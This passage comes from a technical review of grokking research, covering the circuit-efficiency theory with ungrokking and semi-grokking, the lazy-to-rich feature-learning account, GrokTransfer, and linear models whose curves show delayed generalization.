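Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the competing parts directly. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on sparse parity, using three relevant bits out of 40, 1,000 training examples and a small weight decay. At each stage, they identified the neurons that the network's predictions depended on by removing as many of the weakest neurons as they could without changing those predictions.

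The number of active neurons fell by orders of magnitude when the network generalized. In five runs, only six or eight were left at the end. Eight neurons can solve the task if each recognizes one of the eight combinations of three bits, and a more compact design needs six. Until shortly before the network generalized, the surviving neurons had about the same average norm as the others. Then their norm grew rapidly while the rest of the network shrank. The weights that carry out a rule can therefore grow even if the total weight norm falls. Merrill and colleagues believe that this growth causes the network to generalize, but they did not test what happens without it.

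They also found that the network does more than memorize before grokking. In a transformer learning modular addition, test accuracy at that stage matched the share of test pairs whose reverse was in the training set. For example, a network that had seen 3 + 5 could already answer 5 + 3.

### Why a network would switch circuits

Varma and colleagues replaced the general idea that training favours slow patterns with something they could measure. They use the word circuit for any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into logits. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Training with weight decay roughly minimizes

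total loss = cross-entropy loss + ½ × decay strength × (weight norm)².

Once every training answer is right, larger logits reduce the cross-entropy loss and smaller weights reduce the weight decay penalty. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, the network can strengthen it and weaken the memorizing circuit, keeping the logits on the training examples the same while lowering the weight norm and therefore the total loss. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, had suggested in 2021 that general solutions reach a lower loss than overfitted ones, as Liu and colleagues mention in *Omnigrok*.

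On this theory, three ingredients are enough for grokking:

1. The task has a circuit that generalizes as well as one that only memorizes.
2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

To check this, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed tables of answers in place of a neural network. Both tables give the correct answer for every training example, but the memorizing table gives confident wrong answers for the test examples. The simulation multiplies each table's logits by a weight and adds the results. Gradient descent adjusts the two weights.

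"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" controls the speed of learning by making each weight the product of two numbers. The first starts at 0, and the second starts at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the general one. Gradient descent changes each number at a rate proportional to the other, so the general table's first number grows 200 times more slowly at first. Its second number is also 200 times smaller, so the weight itself initially grows 40,000 times more slowly.

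| Simulation | Norm cost of general table | Norm cost of memorizing table | Start of general table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | slow | general table starts to grow noticeably by about step 2,500, and test loss falls late |
| General table less efficient | 4 | 2 | slow | general table never grows, and test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 2 | fast | test loss falls together with training loss |

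The simulation shows that the ingredients can produce grokking, but the researchers put in the difference in efficiency and the slow start by hand, so it does not show whether real networks have them.

### The critical dataset size

Nanda and colleagues had already argued that memorizing takes more weight as the training set grows, while applying the rule does not. A memorizing circuit should therefore become less efficient with each added example, and at some training set size the memorizing and generalizing circuits should be equally efficient.

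Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing requires 0.05 units of norm per example and the general rule requires 100 units regardless of the number of examples.

| Training examples | Cost of memorizing (invented) | Cost of the rule (invented) | More efficient circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | memorizing |
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | neither |
| 4,000 | 200 | 100 | general |

The two circuits are equally efficient at 2,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. The network should grok with far more examples than this and keep memorizing with far fewer. Just above the critical size, switching to the generalizing circuit reduces the parameter norm very little, which may partly explain why grokking takes longer with less data.

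The strength of weight decay should not change the critical dataset size. Stronger decay penalizes both circuits more but doesn't change which one needs less norm, so it should only make the switch between them faster.

The account based on slowly formed embeddings also implies a threshold in the amount of data, so finding one would not by itself favour the efficiency theory. The two accounts differ on what happens when training examples are taken away from a network that has already learned the rule. The efficiency theory implies that the network should go back to memorizing if few enough examples remain. On the embedding account, there is no obvious reason to expect this, because the embeddings have already formed.

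### Testing the predictions

Varma and colleagues made four predictions and tested them on one-layer transformers, mainly on addition modulo 113. They predicted that memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general rule does not. They measured memorizing alone by training networks on random answers, which follow no rule. They measured the rule alone by training networks on large parts of the real table and checking that the trigonometric circuit supplied more than 95 percent of the size of the logits.

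For logits of a given size, networks that had memorized more examples had larger parameter norms. The norm of the networks that generalized didn't depend on the number of examples. Both results agree with the prediction, although they varied considerably between random seeds. Using random answers may also exaggerate the norm a network needs to memorize addition. In the real table, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same answer, so a network can store them as one fact.

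Two further predictions concerned networks that had already generalized. The researchers trained networks on the full table of 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they called ungrokking. As predicted, final test accuracy dropped sharply when the number of examples fell below a threshold, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They repeated the experiment on other modular arithmetic tasks and on permutations. Test accuracy fell in many cases, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

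Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory. The networks lost an ability without training on any new examples, unlike in catastrophic forgetting, where networks lose old abilities when they train on new material. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Varma argued that accounts based on finding the right representation or on a random walk don't predict this loss, because the network already has the solution. The theory predicts that a threshold number of examples exists and that weight decay doesn't change it, but it doesn't predict what that number is.

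The remaining prediction was that near the critical training set size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might use both and get only some of the test examples right. Test accuracy would then rise late but stop at a middling level, which the researchers called semi-grokking.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly a circuit's logits grow with its weights. Let κ be the exponent of that growth, so that doubling all of a circuit's weights multiplies its logits by 2 to the power κ. If κ is 2 or more, concentrating the norm in the most efficient circuit gives the lowest loss. If κ is below 2, returns diminish and a mixture of circuits gives the lowest loss. The simulation used a κ of 1.2, for which the loss is lowest when the memorizing table has one eighth of the general table's weight, even though memorizing is half as efficient.

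To look for semi-grokking in real networks, Varma and colleagues made 200 runs, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly ended in semi-grokking, one of them with a final test accuracy of 83 percent. Many other runs stayed at intermediate test accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55 percent after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 percent as its norm suddenly dropped.

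These runs are weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it. The researchers also suspect that many of the networks would have generalized fully with more training. If so, middling accuracy may be a stage between a less efficient general circuit and a more efficient one rather than a lasting balance.

The critical size also depended on a network's history. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70 percent test accuracy, while networks that had already grokked could keep that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Training therefore does not always find the most efficient combination of circuits. On the same data, networks that started from random weights ended with a higher training loss than networks that started from the general solution, so they had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues call the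 critical size "an oversimplified concept".

### Whether the norm or the circuit changes first

*Omnigrok* attributes generalization to a fall in the network's weight norm. The efficiency theory reverses this causal order, because the norm can fall as a result of a more efficient circuit taking over. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds some truth in both views.

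One run that Varma and colleagues examined in detail also gives some support to each. The norm peaked by step 200 and then fell. Until step 1,500, the correct-answer logits from both circuits kept rising as it fell, perhaps because training was removing weights that neither circuit needed. The general circuit's logit overtook the memorizing circuit's during this period, but the test loss started falling only at about step 3,500. The exact timing of the crossover is uncertain because their method tends to overestimate the general circuit.

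The theory can also explain why networks still grokked in later experiments by Truong, Doan and colleagues that held the norm constant. Even when the total norm is fixed, moving some of it from a memorizing circuit to a more efficient generalizing one produces larger logits and lowers the loss.

### Wrong answers in the training set

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, made networks memorize and generalize at the same time. They took the kind of network that Gromov had analysed, with 500 hidden neurons, and trained it on half the addition table modulo 97, with 35 percent of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorized the random answers and still scored close to 100 percent on the test set.

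Only some of the network's neurons had periodic weights. When the researchers deleted the least periodic neurons first, the network stopped giving the wrong answers but kept its test accuracy. When they deleted the most periodic first, it lost test accuracy but still gave the wrong answers. This is more direct evidence for separate mechanisms than a change in norm, because deleting each group had a different effect. In transformers, the mechanisms are less separate. Varma told Filan that memorizing and generalizing circuits share many weights, whereas the theory treats them as independent until their logits are added.

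With strong weight decay, Doshi's network first learned both the rule and the mislabeled exceptions, then forgot the exceptions. Training accuracy fell to about 65 percent while test accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The network gave correct answers even to the training examples that had wrong labels. This fits the efficiency account well, since memorizing each arbitrary exception requires extra weight norm.

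Doshi and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the amount of data needed to generalize, whereas the efficiency theory predicts no effect. Short training may explain the conflict. The theory describes networks that have finished changing, but Doshi and colleagues trained theirs for only 2,000 steps, and those with weak decay may have needed longer. The general solution also appeared without any weight decay, which is harder for the theory to explain.

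### Network size and learning speed

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues extended the theory to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found four outcomes.

| Width | Training examples | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,000 | training and test accuracy both improve after partial memorization | the network is too small to memorize everything |
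| 32 | 2,600 | memorization only | too few examples for the rule to be more efficient |
| 32 | 3,000 | semi-grokking | the two circuits are about equally efficient |
| 64 | 3,000 | grokking | the rule is more efficient |

Huang and colleagues call memorization without later improvement "ungrokking", although these networks had never generalized. Networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to reach nearly perfect test accuracy, while those of width 32 needed about 4,000. The critical dataset size therefore seems to fall as networks get wider.

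This gives an explanation of double descent. A very small network has to learn part of the rule because it can't memorize all the examples. A medium-sized network can memorize them, so it doesn't need the rule. In a larger network, the rule becomes the more efficient choice. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy rose with width, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then rose again. With 4,000 or more, it only rose. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip, and confirmed this with (a + b)² modulo 113, where 3,000 examples gave zero test accuracy at width 24.

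They did not measure how efficient the circuits were at each width, so they did not show why wider networks need less data. A network that only needs more training time could also look as if its dataset were below the critical size. *When Data Falls Short* has the same problem, since it puts the threshold for modular addition and subtraction at about 25 percent of the table after runs of at most 30,000 steps. But one of Varma's semi-grokking runs eventually generalized fully with 12 percent, after 18 million epochs.

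The same paper describes a way to get a network to generalize from less data in a short run. The researchers trained a network on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then used its output probabilities to help train a second network on addition modulo 107. The second network generalized from 20 percent of its table. Without that help, it had failed to do so in 30,000 steps. This is consistent with a critical size, because the probabilities gave the second network information that the plain answers did not contain.

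In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye tested how much learning speed matters. They measured how long transformers of different sizes took to generalize on modular division and to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information. Memorization time depended mainly on how much of a network's capacity the data would fill. According to their fitted formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs and filling half takes about 3,100.

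Small networks generalized without a delay even when they had room to memorize the whole training set, because learning the rule took less time than memorizing. As networks got larger, memorization sped up more than generalization, and a consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorization became faster. This result supports the third ingredient of the efficiency theory and adds a case missing from Huang's four outcomes. However, the measured generalization times don't isolate how long the rule takes to learn, since a network may also memorize some examples along the way.

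Song and Ye also used their fitted formulas to predict that no network size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay with all ten random seeds.

Kataria (2026) found in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* that the amount of data affects grokking time much more than network size does. In a formula fitted to hundreds of runs, doubling the data cuts the time by about three quarters, doubling weight decay cuts it by about a third, and doubling the network size cuts it by only about a sixth. These effects are in the direction the efficiency theory suggests, but the formula gives a finite time for any amount of data, so it can't describe what happens at a critical dataset size.

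### The slow start and the role of weight decay

Varma and colleagues conceded they could not explain why the general circuit develops slowly. In the interview with Filan, Varma favoured an explanation close to Nanda and Lieberum's, that the parts of a general circuit are little use without each other, whereas a network can memorize one example at a time, and each one lowers the loss. There must still be some gradient towards the general circuit at the start, perhaps because the random initial weights already contain a weak version of it.

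The theory also assumes no circuits of intermediate quality between memorizing and following the rule. That is plausible for modular addition, but language requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else. The researchers expect the circuits for these to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, so a single sharp switch is less likely.

Varma and colleagues suggested that some networks grok without weight decay because gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, an effect called implicit regularization. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, for some kinds of network, continuing to lower the cross-entropy loss leads towards solutions with a large margin relative to their norm. If implicit regularization adds to the effect of weight decay, reducing weight decay should slow grokking but not always prevent it.

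This explanation would fit the observed delays, but "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" did not test it. It also has to account for networks whose norm keeps growing while they generalize. These networks could still be shifting towards circuits that produce larger logits relative to their norm. A month later, "Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics" produced grokking without weight decay and explained it by a late change in the network's features, without appealing to efficiency.

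## Late feature learning: the lazy-to-rich account of October 2023

In October 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues at Harvard proposed an explanation of grokking that requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* argues that a network first fits its training data with its initial random features, which stay almost fixed (lazy training), and generalizes later, when it adapts those features to the task (rich training). On this account, the grokking delay is the time the network takes to learn useful features.

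### Fitting data with fixed features

As long as a network's weights w stay close to their initial values w₀, a first-order expansion describes its output for an input x:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

∇f(w₀, x) is the gradient of the network's output, not of the loss. It depends on the input but does not change during training, so its entries act as fixed features, and training changes only how they are combined. The network is then a linear model, even though its features may be complicated functions of the input.

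The expansion is more accurate when the weights move less. For example, a model with a single weight w, which starts at 1, might produce the output α(w² − 1), where α is a fixed multiplier. If the target output is 1 and α is 1, the weight must grow to 1.41, and the output's gradient grows by 41 percent on the way. If α is 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the gradient changes by 0.5 percent. A large output scale therefore makes training lazy. Widening the network, enlarging its initial weights or shrinking the target values can also make training lazy.

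The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are from the network's point of view:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

A training step that corrects the output for x moves the weights along the gradient for x, which also shifts the output for x′ by an amount proportional to the kernel K(x, x′). In lazy training the kernel barely changes, so the output for a new input depends on the training examples that are similar to it under the initial kernel. With squared error, lazy training amounts to kernel regression, a standard statistical method.

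A lazy network with enough weights can fit any training answers, but it generalizes well only if inputs that are similar under its kernel also have similar answers. Modular addition does not meet this condition. In an untrained network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, 3 + 5 is more similar to 3 + 6, which shares a symbol with it, than to 4 + 4, which has the same answer. A rich network can change its kernel to suit the task. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that this can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the initial kernel suits the task badly.

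### A quadratic target

Kumar and colleagues built a small model in which they could control both how lazy the network was and how well its initial kernel suited the task. The input x consists of D random numbers, and the target is

y = ½(β · x)²,

where β is a hidden direction. The network averages the outputs of N neurons and multiplies the result by α:

f(x) = α × average of φ(wᵢ · x), where φ(h) = h + ½εh².

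Training adjusts only the neurons' input weights wᵢ. The output scale α controls laziness. The constant ε controls how strongly each neuron responds to the square of its input. Since the target is purely quadratic, a small ε makes the network's initial kernel poorly suited to the task.

With fixed features, the network has to learn a separate coefficient for every product of two input numbers, and there are 5,050 such products for D = 100. The number of examples required is roughly 1 divided by the kernel's eigenvalue for quadratic functions, which also sets how fast a lazy network learns those functions. The paper's main text gives the requirement as D²/(2ε), or 20,000 examples for D = 100 and ε = 0.25. The derivation in its appendix has ε² in place of ε, which agrees with the formula for the kernel and gives 80,000. Both estimates grow with the square of D.

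A network that learns features needs only on the order of D examples, because it just has to find the direction β, which consists of 100 numbers. With more examples than that but fewer than a lazy network needs, a lazy network fails to generalize but a rich one can. A network that starts lazy and becomes rich later should therefore grok. In one set of runs, the network never generalized with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalized without a delay with 500.

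Two averages describe everything the network computes. One is the mean weight vector w̄. The other is the matrix M, the mean of wᵢwᵢᵀ, which records the directions the weights point along, whatever their sign. In these terms,

f(x) = α w̄ · x + ½αε xᵀMx.

The network solves the task exactly when w̄ is zero and M equals ββᵀ/(αε). All the neurons then point along β or directly against it, and their linear parts cancel. In a run that groks, training first enlarges the linear part, because the initial kernel strongly favours linear functions. This helps the network fit its training examples but raises its test loss. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights begin to line up with β, the linear part shrinks, and the test loss falls.

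Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. At very large α, the network stayed close to its initial features and ended with a high test loss. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay, but it improved the final result because a network with worse initial features had to learn better ones.

The model also explains why a network would stop being lazy. The worse the kernel suits the target outputs, the further the weights must move to fit them. On a hard enough task, they move so far that the first-order expansion is no longer accurate, and the features change.

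### Grokking while the norm rises

The network in the polynomial task grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, and its weight norm rose. Kumar and colleagues found the same in a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons, trained with squared error on 90 percent of the addition table modulo 23. Training accuracy became perfect after about 2,000 epochs, and the network generalized after 3,000 to 4,000. That delay is short compared with the one in Power and colleagues' division run, and training on 90 percent of the table makes the task easier. But neither weight decay nor an adaptive optimizer can have caused the delay.

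A rising norm is a stronger counterexample under squared error than under cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, a circuit can become more efficient while the norm grows, but squared error sets a fixed target for each output, which makes that explanation much less plausible. As in Gromov's network, the training loss was still falling after accuracy became perfect, so the weights kept moving.

To test whether laziness controls grokking elsewhere, the researchers varied α on two tasks from earlier work. On MNIST, with the enlarged initial weights from *Omnigrok*, they made the delay disappear by lowering α without changing the initial norm. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analysed, the delay almost vanished at an α of 0.15.

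They also varied the fit between kernel and task while holding α fixed. They trained on random inputs and used eigenvectors of the initial kernel as targets, ranked from easiest to hardest for a lazy network to learn. With the first eigenvector as the target, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it failed to generalize, although more data could make the harder targets learnable. This is good evidence that a mismatch between the initial features and the task can delay generalization, because the inputs and the type of network stayed the same.

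### Another reading of large weights and slingshots

The lazy-to-rich account explains the findings about weight norm without requiring general solutions to have small weights. Large initial weights delay generalization because they make the network lazy. In the one-weight example, a weight that starts at 10 with α = 1 has to change by only 0.5 percent to raise the output by 1, as does a weight that starts at 1 with α = 100. Kumar and colleagues found a similar equivalence in two-layer networks, where the product of α and the square of the initial weight scale largely determined how far the weights moved and how well the network finally performed. The later finding that networks held at a larger norm grok more slowly also fits this account.

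Kumar and colleagues also questioned the experiment in *Omnigrok* in which one network learns to imitate another. The experiment counts an answer as correct if it falls within a chosen distance of the true value. When they varied that distance, the same run seemed to show grokking at some distances but not others, while its training and test losses fell together throughout.

On this account, weight decay speeds up grokking by pushing the network out of lazy training. Earlier theory had shown that weight decay changes the kernel at a rate proportional to its strength, which would explain why the time to generalize is inversely proportional to that strength. In one series of runs, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

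Because grokking occurs under plain gradient descent, slingshots also cannot be its general cause, though they may still help networks trained with Adam change their features. Kumar and colleagues conceded that grokking with adaptive optimizers remained poorly understood.

### Whether the plateau is lazy

The account predicts that the features barely change while the network fits its training data. On modular addition, *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) found that the kernel changed by orders of magnitude more after the network overfitted than before. Very small initial weights, which force the network to leave lazy training before it can fit the data, greatly reduced the delay before generalization. Later theorems for simplified networks also show a fast fitting phase followed by a slow phase.

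Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested a stricter version of the claim, that feature learning begins only when test accuracy starts to rise. They measured how well a network's last hidden layer separates inputs with different answers, using modular addition, rearrangements of five objects and sparse parity. Depending on the task and network, 20 to 80 percent of the total improvement in this separation on training examples came before test accuracy started to rise. On test examples, the share was 5 to 50 percent. In their view, features improve throughout training, but the last layer adapts to the training examples faster than the features improve.

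This rules out a sudden switch at the moment of generalization. It is weaker evidence against a gradual transition, because the period before test accuracy rises includes the whole plateau. A network could fit its training data with nearly fixed features, improve those features slowly during the plateau and still produce these percentages.

Chou and colleagues' MNIST result is harder for the lazy-to-rich account to explain. With enlarged initial weights and only 1,000 images, the features got worse before generalization instead of staying fixed. Under standard training, both the decline and the delay in generalization disappeared. Chou and colleagues therefore call this example spurious, which makes it weaker evidence for any account of ordinary grokking.

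The transformer experiment has a different problem, which is how it scaled the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent with squared error, multiplying the output by α makes the gradient about α² times larger, so Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to keep early training comparable. But Adam already cancels any common scale in the gradients. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) point out in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that dividing the learning rate under AdamW changes the step size and, in common software, the weight decay per step. At an α of 0.15, the rule makes the step size and the weight decay per step about 44 times larger than at an α of 1.

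Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison on addition modulo 113. With the adjusted learning rate, a larger α delayed grokking, as in the original experiment, but with a fixed learning rate it made the network generalize sooner. Because of this reversal, the effect of α in the transformer is weak evidence about laziness, though the experiments with plain gradient descent are unaffected. The transformer's features also changed continuously throughout training.

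Kumar and colleagues had already seen that this transformer departed from its first-order expansion early, even though it grokked later. They concluded that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

A different intervention gives the account some support. A lazy network learns each pattern at a rate proportional to its kernel eigenvalue λ, so patterns with small eigenvalues take the longest to learn. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, used an optimizer that changes the rate to λ/(μ + λ), where μ is a constant. If μ is 1, patterns with eigenvalues of 1 and 100 have rates of 0.5 and 0.99, which differ by a factor of about two instead of a hundred.

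On MNIST with initial weights eight times the usual size, this optimizer shortened the delay, as they had predicted for a network that must first get through a lazy phase. Final test accuracy was lower than with ordinary optimizers, but switching to one of them after the lazy phase restored it. Across the optimizers they tried, networks grokked with rising, falling and steady weight norms. However, these results come from the MNIST setup that Chou and colleagues consider spurious.

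### A badly initialized network

If laziness causes the delay, a better starting point should avoid it. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe grokking as a special case of a network that starts out badly initialized in the lazy regime. They reason from linear networks with two layers, in which each feature's contribution is the product of two weights, a and b. For a target value S, gradient descent changes them at the rates

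da/dt = −b(ab − S) and db/dt = −a(ab − S).

Each weight sets how fast the other changes. If both start small, growth in one speeds up growth in the other, and the features that best match the target grow faster than the rest. If the weights start large relative to the target, small adjustments spread over many features are enough to fit the data, so no feature outgrows the others and training stays lazy.

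Reducing the ratio of the initial weights to the target should therefore shorten the delay. Smaller initial weights, a smaller output scale, larger target values and smaller inputs all reduce it. The balance between layers also matters. Nam and colleagues cite an experiment with a transformer on modular arithmetic in which giving the later layers larger initial weights directed more of the learning to the earlier layers and shortened the delay.

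The scale of the initial weights is not always enough to remove grokking, however. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, still found a delay on addition modulo 113 after carefully tuning that scale, and suggested that lazy training may not be the only cause. They then compared four ways of representing the numbers in the input to the same kind of network:

| Representation | Information it contains | Course of training |
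|---|---|---|
| One-hot | none beyond which number it is | grokking |
| Embedding from an OpenAI text model | general information about the number | grokking |
| Binary digits | size and order | gradual generalization |
| Sines and cosines | position on several circles | generalizes as it memorizes |

The kernel changed in a similar way in all four cases, so one can't tell from a large kernel change alone whether a network will generalize late or at once. The timing depended on whether the representation already suited the task.

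### Borrowing embeddings from a smaller network

This led Xu and colleagues to a method called GrokTransfer. They train a small network on the same data until it has partly generalized, then use its embeddings to initialize a larger one. A random matrix converts them to the larger network's width, and both the matrix and the embeddings remain trainable.

In Xu and colleagues' simplest example, each input has 80,000 values. The correct answer is the product of two of them, each 1 or −1, and the rest are weak noise. A network with 2,048 hidden neurons fitted 400 training examples by the fifth epoch but began to generalize only around the 80th. A network with three hidden neurons can't get more than 75 percent of the answers right, because the two relevant values have four possible combinations and the network needs a neuron for each. Even so, the three neurons learned to pick out the two relevant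 values from the noise. Xu and colleagues proved that, under conditions matching this example, a large network that starts from the features the small network learned fits its training data and generalizes almost perfectly after one step of gradient descent.

The method also worked across different types of network. Embeddings taken from a small fully connected network when it first reached 30 percent test accuracy on modular addition nearly eliminated the delay in an eight-layer transformer. Training took about 74 seconds, including 3 for the small network, compared with 393 seconds from scratch. In a two-layer transformer, the gap between 95 percent training accuracy and 95 percent test accuracy was 46 epochs with this method and 1,119 with Grokfast, which amplifies slowly changing gradients.

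GrokTransfer moves the delay from the large network to a small one that takes less compute to train. When Xu and colleagues took embeddings from the small network before it had grokked, the large network no longer generalized well without a delay. This supports the idea that networks generalize late because useful features take time to form, which Liu and colleagues had proposed for embeddings in 2022. It doesn't show that the large network would otherwise have been lazy or explain why the small network learns its features late.

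### What the network learns after the lazy phase

The lazy-to-rich account predicts when a delay will occur better than it predicts what the network learns afterwards. In the polynomial task, the useful feature is a single direction, which the researchers chose. For modular addition, the account doesn't predict that the network will learn sines and cosines. Rich training also may not lead to a general rule. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) lists three reasons why a network might not grok: it stays lazy, it learns useful features so early that generalization isn't delayed, or it learns features that don't generalize, for example because it has too little data. Kumar and colleagues gave no formula for the length of the delay or the amount of data required, so they didn't explain why grokking time increases steeply on small training sets.

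Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, worked out what could drive the change in features when there is weight decay. In a two-layer network without bias terms, trained with squared error, weight decay prevents a perfect fit. If the kernel stays fixed, the share of each pattern in the answers that remains unlearned is

2λ ÷ (Λ + 2λ),

where λ is the strength of the decay, suitably scaled, and Λ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that pattern. With λ = 0.01, the network leaves 2 percent of a pattern unlearned if its eigenvalue is 1, and 50 percent if its eigenvalue is 0.02. The largest relative errors are therefore in the patterns that the current features represent worst. These errors keep producing gradients after every training answer is right, and the gradients can strengthen the missing features while weight decay weakens all of them.

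The theory assumes that the errors strengthen the right features, and measurements on addition modulo 97 are consistent with this. Periodic structure in the kernel kept sharpening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, though training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. Like the weight-norm account, the theory predicts that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this on 7,560 small networks learning addition modulo 23, and again on 1,890 transformers, which fall outside the theory's assumptions. They point out that one can't infer from this timing that features are changing, because linear models, whose features never change, can grok on the same schedule.

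## Delayed generalization in linear models, from October 2023

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Its features are fixed, and it has no circuits to choose between. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found that it can still produce the curves of grokking, so the curves alone are not evidence of new features or of a switch between circuits.

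In their setup, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Both are linear with d weights, and each input is a list of d independent random numbers. The student trains on N examples by gradient descent, with squared error and, in the simplest case, no weight decay. If D is the list of differences between the student's weights and the teacher's, then

training loss = DᵀΣD and test loss = DᵀD.

The matrix Σ measures how much the training inputs vary in each direction, which is also how strongly the training loss curves in that direction. In a limited training set, the inputs vary very little in some directions by chance. An error in D along one of those directions barely raises the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so this error raises the test loss as much as any other error of the same size.

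Two directions are enough to produce a long delay. Suppose the training curvatures are 1 and 0.01, and the squared error starts at ½ in each direction. In suitable units of time,

training loss = ½e^(−2t) + ½ × 0.01 × e^(−0.02t) and
test loss = ½e^(−2t) + ½e^(−0.02t).

The training loss falls below 0.01 at time 2.3, when the student has nearly learned the first direction. The test loss also depends on the student learning the second direction, so it takes about 85 times as long to fall below 0.01, at about time 196.

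### What an accuracy threshold adds

Levi and colleagues measured accuracy as *Omnigrok* had, with a threshold for the squared error. In the linear model, accuracy then depends only on the loss, and it reaches 95 percent when the loss falls to a quarter of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.04, the two-direction example gives these values:

| Time | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
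|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 1.000 | 22% | 16% |
| 2.3 | 0.010 | 0.483 | 96% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.184 | 100% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.068 | 100% | 56% |
| 196 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 100% | 96% |

While the loss is far above the threshold, accuracy is proportional to one divided by the square root of the loss. As the loss decays exponentially, accuracy therefore grows exponentially until it levels off near 100 percent. On the logarithmic time axis common in grokking plots, accuracy looks flat and then climbs steeply. Levi and colleagues conclude that the sharp rise can be an artifact of the accuracy measure, because nothing about the student changes when its loss crosses the threshold.

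The choice of threshold also changes how long the delay seems. If the threshold is a loss of 0.00025 instead of 0.01, the student reaches it at about time 150 on the training set and 380 on the test set. The second time is then only about 2.5 times the first, although the loss curves are the same.

Not all of this is an artifact of the threshold, since at time 2.3 the test loss is about 50 times the training loss whatever threshold is used. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* points out that a delay in the loss implies a delay in accuracy, but not the reverse. In the linear model, the threshold explains the jump in accuracy, and the slow direction explains the lag.

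### Why the delay depends on the number of examples

How slow the slowest direction is depends mainly on r = d/N, the ratio of dimensions to training examples. For large random datasets with r below 1, the smallest curvature is (1 − √r)², and Levi and colleagues derived

grokking delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) ÷ (2 × learning rate × (1 − √r)²).

At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for r = 0.1, 720 for r = 0.5, 56,000 for r = 0.9 and 10 million for r = 0.99. The formula assumes a strict accuracy threshold, but it reproduces the steep increase in the delay as the training set shrinks towards a critical size, which is hard to explain with several other accounts.

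With fewer examples than dimensions, the training inputs don't vary in some directions. Training never corrects the student's errors in those directions, so a share 1 − 1/r of the initial test loss remains. Weight decay removes only part of this loss, because it pulls the student's weights towards zero rather than towards the teacher's.

The same formulas, with a rescaled learning rate, closely matched a two-layer network with 200 nonlinear hidden neurons. That network was wide enough to stay close to lazy training, so the match isn't evidence that the result holds for networks that learn features.

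### Noise that almost fits the training set

The test loss in this model can only fall, but in Power and colleagues' division run it rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024), Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai studied a linear classifier whose test loss does rise at first.

The data form two clouds, one for each class. The clouds lie far apart along one axis and spread out randomly in d other directions, which carry no information about the class. The classifier has one weight for the axis that separates the clouds and d weights for the noise directions. It is trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

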